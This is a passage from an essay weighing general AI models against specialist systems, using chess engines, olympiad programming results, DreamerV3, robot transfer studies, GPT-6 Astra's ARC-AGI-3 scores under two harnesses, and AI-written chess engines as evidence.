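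The leading engine is Stockfish. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines, rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer Random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. This rating can't be compared directly with the language models' ratings because the scales differ, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains that Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second, whereas language models rely on recognizing patterns.

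The chess engine beats the language models with fewer resources. It runs on a home computer and uses at most a few cents' worth of electricity per game, while a game by Astra costs at least $1.58. This is good evidence that a specialist can be both better and cheaper. It is weaker evidence that breadth caused the difference, because chess was a tiny part of the language models' training and they usually play without running a search program.

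Language models improve at chess as their general abilities grow, but progress hasn't been steady. On the same scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 has a rating of 1085, with a margin of error of about 400 points. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated the best model it tested at only 758, on a different scale, even though such models excel at mathematics and programming. One version of GPT-3.5 from 2023, built to continue a text, has a rating of 1643, while a chat version from the same year has −250. Training for conversation may have made the chat version worse at chess, or it may have received the game in a less helpful format.

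### The tuned model and its successor

A general model overtook a specialist in programming contests within months. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, with o1-ioi and o3. OpenAI prepared o1-ioi, a version of o1, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. o3 is the next general model. The table shows the three models' ratings on simulated contests from the website CodeForces.

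| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, after further training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, after also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with its complete selection strategy | 2214 |
| o3, an early version | 2724 |

For the olympiad, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on invented test cases, ranked the groups, and submitted at most 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, while random choices from the same candidates would have scored 156. OpenAI later sampled 1,024 programs from o3 for each of the same six problems and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

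The model o3 learned an olympiad strategy without anyone designing one for it. For some problems, it wrote a slow program that was easy to get right, then checked its fast program's answers against the slow program's.

o3 also had much more training computation than o1, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, though it is often read as a defeat for specialization. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi is fairer because they share a starting point. Specialization added 541 rating points in that case, 407 of them from the selection strategy. Tuning a model for one job can improve it a great deal, though the next general model may make that work obsolete.

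Hand-designed strategies also remained useful after o3. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes reaching gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. These researchers too generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. This procedure was the specialized part, and another team can reuse it with a better model.

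### One method, many tasks and bodies

DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program that Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The tasks ranged from video games to controlling simulated robots, and DreamerV3 did better than methods that experts had tuned for particular kinds of task. Without human examples, it also learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which requires a long series of steps.

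DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains on events that model predicts. Its builders didn't have to write in assumptions about each game, contrary to what the 2008 mailing-list writer would have expected. The result shows that a learning method can be broad with little or no loss of performance. But DreamerV3 trains a new network for each task, so it doesn't test what happens when one network has to learn every task.

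Robot experiments address that question more directly. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from 22 types of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a small network trained on data from many robots did better than networks trained for one robot, but in laboratories with plenty of data it did worse. A much larger shared network did better than the single-robot networks even where data was plentiful. The researchers concluded that the small shared network lacked the capacity to absorb so much varied data.

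In 2025 a team at the Toyota Research Institute trained a network on many tasks that robots perform with their hands, then trained it further on one task at a time. They compared it with networks trained only on that task, and the people running the trials didn't know which network controlled the robot. The broadly trained networks were more successful, and in harder conditions they needed three to five times less data to learn a new task.

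The test fixed the number of demonstrations of the new task, which robot owners are usually short of, but the broadly trained network had far more data in total. The best robots in this test were specialists by the end, since each had finished its training on a single task. Training them broadly first reduced the number of demonstrations of that task they needed.

### GPT-6 Astra inside two harnesses

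OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which leaves little room for a specialist system to do better. OpenAI also presents the model as a leader in programming, science and office work. In 2024, when specialist systems seemed the more promising route in mathematics, Google DeepMind used two of them to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, it reached gold-medal level with a version of its general model, Gemini. None of these comparisons controlled for the resources each system used.

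Astra's other notable result is on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns something new. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and return its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and compresses a long history instead of letting it overflow. The table gives the score and total cost at three levels of reasoning effort.

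| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with reasoning switched off in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

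OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

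So some of the assumptions that make Astra an efficient learner are outside the model, namely that past conclusions remain useful and that a summary can replace a full record. These assumptions are hardly narrow, because they aren't specific to puzzles and OpenAI uses the same settings in its chat and programming products. But a person chose them, and they suit the way OpenAI trained the model. Any description of how general Astra is should therefore specify whether it refers to the model alone or the model with its harness. ARC Prize regards the Standard figure as the fair one for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

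In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence that a broad system can learn some new tasks from very little experience. However, the games are closed and predictable, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. A broad system may also use more parameters and training data than puzzles of this general kind require. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with only seven million parameters and no prior training on other data achieved competitive results on ARC Prize's earlier tests.

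### General systems that build specialists

A general system can build tools for particular jobs instead of doing every job itself. In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra built different tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game.

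A similar division of labour can produce strong chess. Dylan (*Sable 1.6*, 2026) describes a chess engine whose code Anthropic's model Claude wrote in about a week, and estimates its rating at about 3200 on CCRL's scale for engines. Another forum member, chessica (*Sable 1.6*, 2026), arrived at about 3356, but anchored it to a rough midpoint of the ratings Google returned for Stockfish. Neither rating is official, but the engine is almost certainly much stronger than any language model that chooses its own moves.

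The case of Sable fits the middle position better than it fits Goldfeder and colleagues' view, because the general program that wrote Sable can write other specialists too. Goldfeder and colleagues can still point out that a specialist does the playing, since Sable is extremely narrow and learned to evaluate positions only from games against itself.

It matters whether the system builds its tools or only calls them. A language model that sends a protein sequence to AlphaFold depends on the engineers who built AlphaFold, and can do nothing for a problem that nobody has written a tool for. A model that writes a new solver for an unfamiliar maze has itself supplied the assumptions about that maze. Sable falls in between, because Dylan designed the approach, ran the training and debugged the process, and Claude had probably learned many chess-programming techniques from text published over decades.

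### Proteins and laundry again

The claim that one system should not fold both proteins and laundry is plausible for a small network. The two tasks seem to have little in common beyond the laws of physics, so practice with shirts would do little to improve protein folding, and the tasks would compete for the network's parameters. A specialist should then perform better, just as laboratories with plenty of their own data did better without the small shared robot network.

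The claim is weaker for jobs that have more in common. A robot that folds laundry will probably learn faster if it has also handled dishes, and a program that predicts how proteins fold can apply much of the same chemistry to RNA. The claim also weakens as capacity grows. Even if 1,000 jobs had nothing in common and each needed a billion parameters, one network would need a trillion parameters, and a router could keep only about a billion active at any moment. Storage would then grow in proportion to the number of jobs, rather than exponentially as the 2008 writer feared, though that may still be a good reason to buy a separate laundry robot.

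Nobody knows how closely real networks follow this arithmetic. A good test would be to train a protein specialist and a laundry specialist, each with a fixed budget of data and computation, and then train two joint networks, one with a single budget and one with both budgets combined. If the network with the combined budget performed worse than the specialists, the difference would measure interference. If the network with a single budget matched them, the jobs would have more in common than they appear to. Repeating this with more jobs and larger networks would show how much capacity each extra job requires.

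None of the comparisons above does this. The robot experiments cover related jobs, the mixture-of-experts experiments cover only text, and OpenAI hasn't fully published the training budgets for o3 and Astra. Cost per use is also hard to compare, because a general model may cost dollars to run on a task that a small specialist does for a fraction of a cent, but preparing the general model for a task that arises only once may cost nothing extra.
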